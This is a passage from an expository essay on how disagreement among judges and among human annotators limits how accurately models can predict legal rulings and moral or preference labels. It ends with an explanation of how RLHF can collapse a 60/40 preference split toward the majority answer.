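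A difficulty rating is therefore hard to interpret without the vote that goes with it. Suppose nine of ten judges find a violation and rate the difficulty at 2 out of 10, while the tenth finds none and rates it at 8. The average is 2.6, which correctly suggests a fairly clear case. A researcher who asked only the tenth judge would class the case as one of the hardest in the sample. The same caution applies to Xie and colleagues' study, in which employment law experts were right on only 48% of the cases they marked as uncertain. Some of those cases may have been close, but in others the experts may have leaned towards an answer that most of their colleagues would have rejected.

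## Like cases before different judges, and one case before many deciders

A ruling can depend on the judge as well as the case. The ideal test would have two judges decide the same dispute separately, but courts almost never do this. The closest substitute in ordinary practice is random assignment. If a court randomly assigns cases from one pool, the judges' caseloads should be alike on average, so large differences in results must come mostly from the judges.

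### Asylum decisions in the same building

Asylum applicants in the United States must show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared the officials who decide these claims, using data that included about 140,000 decisions by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%.

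These two judges were the court's extremes, but the others also varied widely. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. If the average were 40%, that would mean below 20% or above 60%. The asylum officers who interview many applicants before any court hearing also differed. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%.

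Some of this disagreement is about credibility rather than law. An applicant often has no evidence except their own account, so the official must decide whether to believe it. Two judges may read the statute the same way and still reach different results because one is more suspicious of applicants.

The gaps have persisted. TRAC, an American research project that publishes government records, compared judges' decisions over the six years ending in August 2025. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges' asylum grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These ranges are less reliable evidence about the judges than the Miami comparison because they combine applicants of all nationalities, with and without lawyers. They also cover years in which policy changed, so a judge who decided most of their cases in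 2021 may look more generous than one who decided most of them in 2025.

Researchers also need to check that cases were assigned to judges at random. *The Judge Variable* summarises an asylum study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which the judges with the lowest grant rates heard a disproportionate share of claims by minors and LGBT applicants. In that study, simply comparing grant rates would mix up differences between judges with differences between claims.

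TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied asylum in 94% of cases in June 2026. In less than two years, 279 judges had resigned or lost their jobs, equal to 38% of the number in post beforehand. Judges who stayed also became stricter, with three-quarters of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout the six years from 2021 denying a larger share in 2026 than in 2021.

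Someone who always predicted a denial would therefore have been right 94% of the time in June 2026. In August 2024, when judges granted asylum in 38% of cases, the same person would have been right at most 62% of the time. New judges and new policies can make rulings this much easier to predict without making the "well-founded fear" standard any clearer.

### From grant rates to disagreement

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, derives a minimum and a maximum for how often two judges would disagree if both decided the same cases. As in the earlier example of two appeals judges, the minimum is the gap between their grant rates. If a clerk assigns claims at random to one judge who grants 30% and another who grants 70%, they would disagree on at least 40 of every 100 claims, and on exactly 40 if the second would grant every claim that the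 first would grant. They would disagree on all 100 if the first would grant exactly the 30 that the second would refuse.

In general, if the two judges grant shares a and b of the claims, the share on which they disagree must lie between

|a − b| and the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b

This limits how accurate a forecaster can be without knowing which judge will hear the claim. In the most favourable pattern, both judges would grant 30 of 100 claims, both would refuse another 30, and they would disagree on the other 40. If each judge is equally likely to get the case, the best forecaster would be right about all 60 agreed claims and, on average, half of the other 40, for an accuracy of 80%.

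| What the forecaster knows | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither the judge nor the claim | 50% |
| Only the judge | 70% |
| Only the claim | 80% |
| Both | 100% |

The 70% in the table comes from always predicting "refuse" for the first judge and "grant" for the second. The 100% requires that each judge would decide the same claim the same way every time, which Fischman also assumes for simplicity. It would be lower if a judge sometimes decided the same claim differently. If the two judges disagreed on more than 40 claims, knowing only the claim would help less, and if they disagreed on all 100, it would not help at all.

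In a working draft of the article, Fischman applied this method to 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these claims, grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%. Fischman counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals because applicants assigned to strict judges were more likely to give up. Leaving those claims out would have made strict judges look more generous than they were.

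Two of these judges chosen at random would have disagreed on between 29% and 52% of the claims. Fischman also calculated that if every claim had one legally correct answer, the judges must have decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If all the decisions were legally acceptable, the law must have left at least 84% of the claims open.

The 20% figure also limits forecasting. A forecaster who does not know the judge has to give one answer for each claim, and the calculation shows that any such set of answers, whether from the law or a forecaster, must differ from at least 20% of the judges' decisions. So even someone who had read every file and knew all the judges' habits could not have been right more than 80% of the time without knowing who would hear each claim, information a clerk could have supplied.

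### Equal grant rates do not prove agreement

Judges with the same grant rate may still grant asylum to different people, so similar rates cannot show that the choice of judge matters less, even if it does. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which covers 2016 to 2021, suggests that the choice may matter less in courts such as Atlanta and Sacramento, where judges had similar denial rates.

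Dividing the claims into groups can reveal disagreement that overall grant rates hide. Suppose one judge grants 80% of Chinese claims and 20% of Colombian ones, the other does the reverse, and the court hears equal numbers of each. Both judges have an overall grant rate of 50%, but they must disagree on at least 60% of the claims in each group. The method works only if the researcher chooses groups that the judges treat differently.

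When judges vote on the same cases, we can count their disagreements directly instead of relying on these bounds. On the Supreme Court from 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side in 29% of cases and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, fairly close to the minimum, because Thomas rarely took the liberal side when Ginsburg did not. Asylum judges may follow a similar pattern, with the stricter judge rarely granting a case that the more lenient one would deny, but we can't tell from their grant rates.

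### Models of individual judges

If it matters who the judge is, a model trained on one judge's past rulings should predict that judge's rulings better than a general model does. *The Judge Variable* tests this on 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts about where children should live after their parents separate. The courts chose the mother's home in 67% of rulings, the father's in 22% and each in turn in 10%. The study trained a separate model for each of 13 judges and a general model on the rulings of all the other judges. France makes it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so the study replaced the names with dictionary words.

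The best model of a single judge had a macro F1 of 0.929, while the general model's best score was 0.826. This gap exaggerates the benefit of knowing the judge, because the two scores come from different algorithms and different test cases, and the first is based on only 63 rulings. In a second run with the training data balanced differently, the same judge's model made six mistakes instead of three, and its F1 fell to 0.865. In that run, the general model predicted the same 63 rulings better, with an F1 of 0.886.

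A fairer comparison uses the same algorithm for the general model and the judge's own model, and tests both on that judge's cases. The judge's own model did better for all 13 judges with one algorithm and for nine with each of the other two. The average gain in F1 was between 0.03 and 0.06, which is still notable because the general model was trained on about 20 times as many rulings as a typical single-judge model.

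Some of this gain may have nothing to do with the judges. Most of them sat in different cities, so a model of one judge may also have learned about local families, lawyers and housing. The study also counts one ruling per child and sets aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing. If some siblings were split between the training and test sets, a judge's own model could have learned one child's outcome from a brother's or sister's. The general model could not have gained this way, because it was trained on none of these judges' cases. Comparing judges in the same court and keeping siblings in the same set would remove both problems.

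The study presents its results as support for legal realism, the view that rulings depend on judges as well as on rules. French law leaves room for this because the Civil Code lists matters that a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but does not rank them or favor one arrangement. A judge who usually gives great weight to keeping a child near school can therefore be predictable even though the law would have allowed a different result.

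But the law also accounts for some of the predictability. A French court may not go beyond what the parties request, and the parents' requests and the child's wishes were by far the most useful information for every model. Without them, F1 fell by as much as 0.3. A model of one judge could also predict well if that judge consistently misapplied a clear rule, so we could not tell from its accuracy whether the law allowed the judge's habits.

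In the asylum study by Barale and colleagues, F1 rose from 0.898 to 0.938 when the test covered only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who almost never did. This rise is expected, because knowing which of these judges decided a case is nearly enough to predict the ruling. A model can therefore score above 0.9 while learning very little about who qualifies as a refugee.

### The same file on many desks

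Studies that rely on random assignment compare judges' averages, so they cannot identify the cases on which judges would disagree. To find those cases, researchers have to give several judges the same file. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, which Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published in 1974, is the best-known early attempt. Fifty federal trial judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same 20 files, drawn from real cases, and chose a sentence for each defendant.

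In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison.

The second result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because unanimity among 50 judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently had a 97% chance of giving the usual answer, all 50 would give it only about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22), close to the observed four cases out of 20. The real files probably included both clear and close cases, but the count of unanimous cases alone does not show how many were close. The range of sentences for extortion is more striking, although it reflects only the two most extreme judges.

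At that time, federal judges could generally choose any sentence up to the statutory maximum, so the judge who chose three years and the judge who chose 20 could both have been acting lawfully. Even with the complete file, a forecaster could not have given the defendant a useful estimate without knowing the judge.

Critics of such studies object that reading a file differs from judging a case because the judges do not hear lawyers argue for each side, need not write reasons, and do not send anyone to prison. Fischman suggests sentencing councils as a more credible source of evidence. In these councils, several judges separately recommend a sentence for a real offender and then discuss it.

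Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn made the task more realistic in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, using briefs adapted from a real case at an international tribunal, and asked them to write reasons. The four versions of the file differed in whether the precedent favoured the defendant and whether legally irrelevant details made the defendant fairly sympathetic or unsympathetic.

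The precedent had no detectable effect. The judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant about 45 percentage points more often than that of the sympathetic one. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

With only about 15 judges for each defendant, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 30 points either way. The effect of sympathy is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With so few judges, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The judges' reasons suggest that a published judgment may leave out something that changed the result, so it may not reliably show why the court ruled as it did.

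### Giving the judges' files to language models

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the judges' decisions, the model's followed the precedent closely and did not clearly depend on the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tried several prompts meant to make it decide more like a human judge, with little success. They describe it as a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and ignores everything else.

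*Silicon Formalism* (2026) extended the comparison using an experiment in which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. GPT-5 always chose the answer that the researchers considered legally correct, while the judges chose it 52% of the time.

If the researchers were right about the law, the judges divided almost evenly on a settled question. Disagreement among qualified people who have read the same file is therefore weaker evidence that the law is indeterminate than it seems. The vote does not show why the judges disagreed. Some may have made mistakes on an unfamiliar problem that they had less than an hour to solve. Others may have thought that the supposedly correct answer was unjust, or that the rule was more flexible than the researchers allowed.

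Running one model many times on one file is closer to asking one judge repeatedly than to asking many judges, because every run uses the same training. The model's perfect record therefore does not show that other judges would agree, and in this experiment they did not.

### Asking twenty times

Posner and Saran used materials with an answer they could defend as correct. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used harder material, 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one of three judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. The names were changed, and o1 was instructed to make both sides equally strong. The researchers then asked three other models which side should win, putting each question to each model 20 times.

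The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. This should in theory make the model give the same answer every time, but tiny rounding differences can arise when a company's servers run the calculation in a different order. A small difference early in a long legal analysis can then lead to a different conclusion. The researchers could not check whether this caused any variation in the answers, because the models are proprietary.

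| Model | Questions with at least one inconsistent answer | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. For example, when given the same question about a restriction on commercial speech, each model sometimes answered that the restriction went further than necessary and sometimes that it did not.

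The inconsistency figures, like the count of unanimous sentences, need careful reading. A question counted as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had only about one differing answer. A model with a 3% chance of departing from its usual answer on each attempt would do so at least once in 20 attempts 46% of the time. A user who asked GPT-4o one of these questions twice would therefore have received different answers much less often than the 43% suggests.

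Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance and Gemini slightly less. But they calculated their margin of error, about one percentage point, as if all 10,000 answers were independent, when there were only 500 different questions. Counting questions instead gives a margin of about four points, so none of the three models clearly differs from chance. This poor forecasting is unsurprising, since the judges themselves had disagreed and the summaries were written to hide which arguments were stronger.

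All of these models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In a test on 50 of the questions, o1, which reasons at length before answering, was inconsistent on 28%, even though its temperature was fixed at a setting that adds randomness. More capable models may well be more consistent, as GPT-5's record in the car accident case suggests, but that case had a clearer answer than these questions did.

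### Asking in other words

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that these questions require a model to weigh every issue in a case, and that many proposals for using language models in court are narrower. A judge might ask only whether the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance policy covers a particular job. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested models on questions about the meaning of legal texts and found that their answers depended heavily on how he phrased the question.

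Rewording a question is a better test than repeating it, because it shows how much the answer depends on something that should not matter. Suppose a model gives one side a 51% probability and runs at temperature zero on a computer that makes no rounding differences. It will give the same answer 20 times out of 20, so repeating the question mostly tests the computer system. A new wording with the same legal content may still change the answer.

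A careful test would do both, and would also swap the order of the parties, since a model may favour whichever side is presented last. It should report the share of answers for each side, because a 19-to-one split is very different from a ten-to-ten split, even though Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's main result counts both as unstable.

### A stable answer is not a settled question

Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, although appeals judges who had read the full briefs disagreed about every one of the 500. A model can be stable on a question because the law is clear, because its training favours one kind of argument, or because the summary accidentally favours one party. The three models agreed with one another on 70 to 79% of answers but with the courts on only about half. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest slanted summaries and similar training as possible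 reasons. Agreement between models is therefore not much better evidence that the law is settled than one model's stability.

An unstable answer also doesn't prove that the law was open. If open law caused the instability, the models should have been unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. The correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Some of the instability had a shared cause, which could be a close legal question or just a confusing summary, but most of it was specific to one model. A weak model could also give unstable answers about a clear rule because it has not learned the rule.

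*Caveat Lector* (2024) adds that contradictory answers may all be defensible when a question allows several legal approaches, so a lawyer who receives two of them has to assess each on its merits, not by how often it appears.

Human judges, too, can agree with one another and still be wrong. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who never disagree because they decide every case wrongly in exactly the same way. When a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, disagreement rises while the error rate falls. If a single stable model decided every asylum claim in New York, the large gaps between judges would disappear, and anyone with access to the model could predict its rulings by running it on the same file, but it might still refuse some people who were entitled to asylum.

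## How far people agree in moral and preference data

Developers teach language models what people approve of partly by collecting human judgments. For a moral dataset, several people read a short anecdote and judge whether someone in it did wrong. For a preference dataset, several people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The majority's choice usually becomes the label, as in most court datasets. If people often disagree about such questions, these datasets should have accuracy ceilings, as court data do. Researchers can estimate these ceilings more directly than in law because they can ask many people the same question.

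### The best possible score on Scruples

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote to blame the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody, or to ask for more information. The median anecdote has only eight votes. In one anecdote, the poster told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door, and all seven readers who voted blamed the salesperson. Other anecdotes divided readers.

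To find out how well a perfect model could do, Lourie and colleagues imagined a predictor that is given the share of the whole community that would choose each verdict, but not which members voted. It always predicts the community's most common verdict, and it counts as wrong if a different verdict got the most votes.

Nobody knows the community's true shares, so the method infers them from the votes. It first fits a Dirichlet distribution to the whole dataset. This distribution describes how likely each combination of shares is before anyone votes on an anecdote. For each anecdote, the method then updates the distribution with that anecdote's votes and averages the ideal predictor's score over the result.

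In a simplified version, there are only two verdicts, five people vote on each anecdote, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand. After a 4–1 vote, the probability density of the community's share p on the majority's side is 30p⁴(1 − p). The chance that most of the community agrees with the four is the part of this distribution above 50%:

∫ from 0.5 to 1 of 30p⁴(1 − p) dp = 57/64 ≈ 0.89

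| Votes | Chance that the community's majority agrees |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98% |
| 4–1 | 89% |
| 3–2 | 66% |

A dataset with one anecdote of each kind would have an estimated ceiling of 84%, the average of the three.

This ceiling depends on both how many people voted and how divided they are. If 50 people had voted 30–20, the same split as 3–2, the chance of a match would rise from 66% to about 92%. The community would be just as divided, and a forecaster guessing one random reader's verdict would still be right only about 60% of the time.

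Lourie and colleagues also paid people to say which of two short actions was less ethical, such as telling a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The macro F1 scores on the two tasks were:

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.707 | 0.846 |

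Both ceilings are well below 1. On the anecdotes, however, the model's score was further below the ceiling than the ceiling was below a perfect score, so most of the model's error was avoidable. The human score was also far below the ceiling. Much stronger models have since replaced the one tested.

In simulations, the estimated F1 was within about 3% of the true value even with three votes per item. But the simulated voters were independent, while forum readers can see earlier replies. If those replies sway them, the votes will be more lopsided than the community's opinion and the estimated ceiling will be too high. The method does avoid the problem with the blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, because the readers and the model judge the same text.

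### Datasets without the disputed cases

By contrast, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples, to test whether models know widely shared moral judgments. They had other workers relabel the examples and threw out those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Their longer stories came from a forum like the one behind Scruples, but they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

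The ceiling on such data is close to 100% by construction. A RoBERTa model, the type that scored 0.305 on the Scruples anecdotes, got 90% of the commonsense judgments in ETHICS right on the ordinary test set and 63% on a set chosen to be hard for models. The tasks and measures differ, so these figures do not show how much the filtering raised the score. But the ETHICS results alone give no indication of how often people disagree about everyday moral questions.

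Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 disputed stories, on which the vote was between 40–60 and 60–40. When they compared a randomly chosen disputed story with a clear one, models were less certain about the disputed story 56 to 69% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore do well on questions with agreed answers and still be poor at recognising disputed ones.

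Even the filtered questions produce some disagreement. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) picked 500 ETHICS items that depended on moral considerations and had three people judge each one afresh. Any two of them agreed 88% of the time, which implies that about 18% of the items split two to one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88 to 89% of items. The average annotator was in the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote helped to form it. The models' scores are not comparable with the 88% agreement between annotators, which measures agreement with another individual rather than with the majority.

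### Agreement in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared answers from language models. It counted a comparison as disputed if the annotators preferred different answers and at least one felt strongly. Of the roughly 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref, 39% were disputed, as were 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 understates the disagreement because it leaves out the comparisons where annotators disagreed most.

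Agreement varies with the subject. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 answer pairs on legal questions, reports agreement of around 80% on a small sample that was judged twice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more about law than about the arts or daily life.

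The second paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Its own model scored 66%, and it concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous comparisons. But agreement between two people is usually lower than the ceiling. If a share m of experts prefers one report, then:

chance that two experts agree = m² + (1 − m)²

chance that the best predictor matches one expert = m

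When 80% of experts prefer one of two reports, two experts agree only 68% of the time, but a predictor that always names the more popular report matches a single expert 80% of the time. If experts split in the same proportion on every comparison, agreement of 71.4% would mean a ceiling of 83% for predicting one expert and 92% for predicting the majority of three. The ceiling would be as low as 71% only if experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison. Three votes per comparison are too few to tell which case is closer to the truth, so the model could have been five points short of the ceiling or more than 25.

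### Error, vague questions, taste and values

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed comparisons to find out why people had disagreed. A dispute could have more than one cause. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Vague requests contributed to about a fifth of the disputes in each dataset. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the database program and the other replied as if it were the server.

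Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differences in values were clearest when a model had refused a request on safety grounds, such as one about physically disciplining a pet. Such cases made up 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. These percentages are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately on what caused the disagreements.

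Many of these disagreements would shrink with more information. A user who asks for a short answer tells annotators which length to prefer, and a clearer request can be read only one way. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. A preference for short answers is systematic, so a model could predict it if given the annotator's identity, just as a forecaster can better predict the outcome of an asylum claim after learning which judge will hear it.

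Disagreement about values can remain when everyone has understood the facts. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas after being shown the consequences of each choice. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described, but two annotators agreed on which action was preferable only about two-thirds of the time. Careless reading can't easily explain the gap, because it should have lowered agreement on both questions.

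### Asking the same person twice

People may also disagree with their own earlier answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Even a predictor that knew everyone's usual answer would therefore have been wrong up to a fifth of the time on the hardest choices. An earlier, smaller experiment, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found that people were less consistent on controversial choices.

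People's answers can change within minutes. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults ten scenarios in which an AI system had to put one value before another. Participants saw each scenario twice in one sitting, with the options in a different order. Between 11.5% and 26.7% changed their answer, depending on the scenario. Participants took about nine seconds longer on the scenarios where they switched, which suggests that many were nearly indifferent between the options.

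People also change their minds when comparing chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the repeated comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. These percentages are rough because only ten people took part, but they show why a label based on one person's slight preference contains little information.

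Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings do not express a preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between requests with the same meaning. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

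When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority view of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The new labels are not necessarily better, because filtering for consistency may have selected strict raters as well as careful ones. Consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful on average, and someone can be consistent by giving nearly every request a harm score of 100 without thinking about any of them.

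### Models against the human vote

A model can match most majority labels and still misrepresent how divided people are. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from the forum used for Scruples and reworded them to make them harder to recognise. They asked ten models for a verdict on each dilemma once for every human vote it had received, about 32 times on average. Human agreement on the dilemmas was spread almost evenly between 50 and 100%, so the 95% rule used for ETHICS would have excluded more than four-fifths of them.

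The models came close to the human vote when nearly everyone agreed. When people split about evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models was off by 34 points on average, equivalent to choosing one side of a 50–50 dilemma 84% of the time. The small sample of 32 votes doesn't explain most of this gap, since even a model that matched the community exactly would be off by only about 10 points.

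Mitic and colleagues found the same one-sidedness in 23 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6. The figures below leave out people and models that changed their answer when the options changed places:

| Choice | People | All 23 models | Newest model in each of six families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk through an impulsive resignation before writing the letter | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| Put honesty before autonomy when a user wants to replace chemotherapy | 62% | 99% | 99% |
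| Write a satirical sketch with male stereotypes as requested | 74% | 30% | 22% |

Neither experiment shows that the models can't predict how much people disagree. The researchers asked for a verdict, not a forecast of how people would vote, and a model could always recommend talking through a resignation yet correctly predict that a third of people would object. Developers may also want consistent behaviour on such questions. But using the verdicts in place of a survey would make people look far more united than they are.

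*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a related weakness in models that rate answers. The correlation between one Llama 3.1 model's scores and human scores was 0.43 across 500 pairs of answers and 0.25 on the 60% on which people disagreed most. Some decline is likely even for an ideal model, because human scores are less reliable when people disagree.

### Court rulings and moral labels

| | Court ruling | Moral or preference label |
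|---|---|---|
| Effect | Binds the parties and may guide later courts | Settles nothing outside the dataset |
| Reasons | Courts usually publish them | Annotators usually give none |
| Material | The whole file and both sides' arguments | The same short text that the model receives |
| Choice of cases | Parties sue and fail to settle | Researchers or forum users pick them |
| Second decision on the same question | Very rare | Easy to arrange |

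Disagreement between people limits how accurately a model can predict moral judgments, as it does with court decisions, and knowing who is deciding helps prediction in both cases. In the kidney experiment, models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's choices better than a model trained on everyone's, though the algorithms also differed. Agreement does not prove that a judgment is correct in either field.

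A court's majority vote decides the case, while a majority vote among annotators only estimates what a larger group thinks. If the Strasbourg court finds a violation by four votes to three, the state must comply, and a model that predicted a violation was right about a real event. If annotators split 4–3 and the larger group is divided in the same proportion, another seven people drawn from it would produce the opposite majority about 35% of the time. A model marked wrong on such an item may have predicted the larger group's majority view correctly.

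Courts can also settle a question for later cases by explaining their decision, whereas a moral label doesn't settle the next similar question. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that law could supply labels and explanations for more complex scenarios. But they also point out that a legal act can still be wrong, so such labels would be authoritative only about what the law requires. Asking annotators for reasons doesn't solve the problem either. When Machidon and colleagues' annotators explained why an action was wrong, the overlap between their chosen principles averaged only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical lists.

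Hard cases are probably overrepresented in court because many clear disputes settle, but moral datasets are selected differently. ETHICS excludes disputed items, while the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study showed each participant the 15 pairs of answers, out of 100, that differed most. A dataset's rate of disagreement can therefore overstate or understate how often moral questions in general divide people.

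Missing documents may explain much of the error in legal forecasting, but they explain little of the error on Scruples, where readers voted on the same text the model received. The performance ceiling on Scruples is therefore better evidence that people differ, though it is weaker evidence that they would still differ after careful thought. Judges study a file and hear argument, while Mitic and colleagues told their participants to expect 30 to 60 seconds per scenario. Asking annotators again after they had heard the best case for the other side would show how much of the disagreement lasts, although some of the new agreement might be conformity, as it might be on a panel of judges.

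## Ways to train on disputed labels

Suppose people compare two chatbot answers to someone who caught a friend shoplifting, and 60% prefer answer A, which advises reporting the friend, while 40% prefer answer B, which advises a private talk. Developers usually train on such votes in two steps, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From 60/40 to 98/2

First, they train a reward model, which gives each answer a number called its reward. The usual choice, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

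P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For this to equal 60%, the gap must be ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The second step trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model's behaviour before this step. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability), and it is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty weight β sets how much moving away costs. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known formula for the best policy, which for two answers comes to

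new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = starting odds of A × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, so the policy keeps the 60/40 split. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives answer A about 98% of the time.

| Starting probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
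| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

The reward model represents the split correctly in every cell of the table, but the minority answer still almost disappears in the last column. With no penalty, the policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse.

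Developers can also lose the split before the second step. If they replace the votes with a majority label, A wins every time in the reward model's training data, and the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows. At β = 1, a gap of 3 would already give A 95% of the answers.

Whether collapse to the majority answer is a fault depends on the policy's purpose. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while giving A 60% of the time satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. Collapse is therefore better if the goal is to satisfy as many users as possible. It is a fault if the answers are supposed to represent what people think, though even a policy that keeps the 60/40 split gives each user only one side, without indicating that others disagree.

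To keep the proportions, Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The best policy is then 60/40 regardless of the starting model. The simple version also spreads probability over meaningless text, so they applied the bonus only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, the distance between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. They did not compare the policy with people directly, so any mistakes in the reward model carry over.

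### Dropping disputed items

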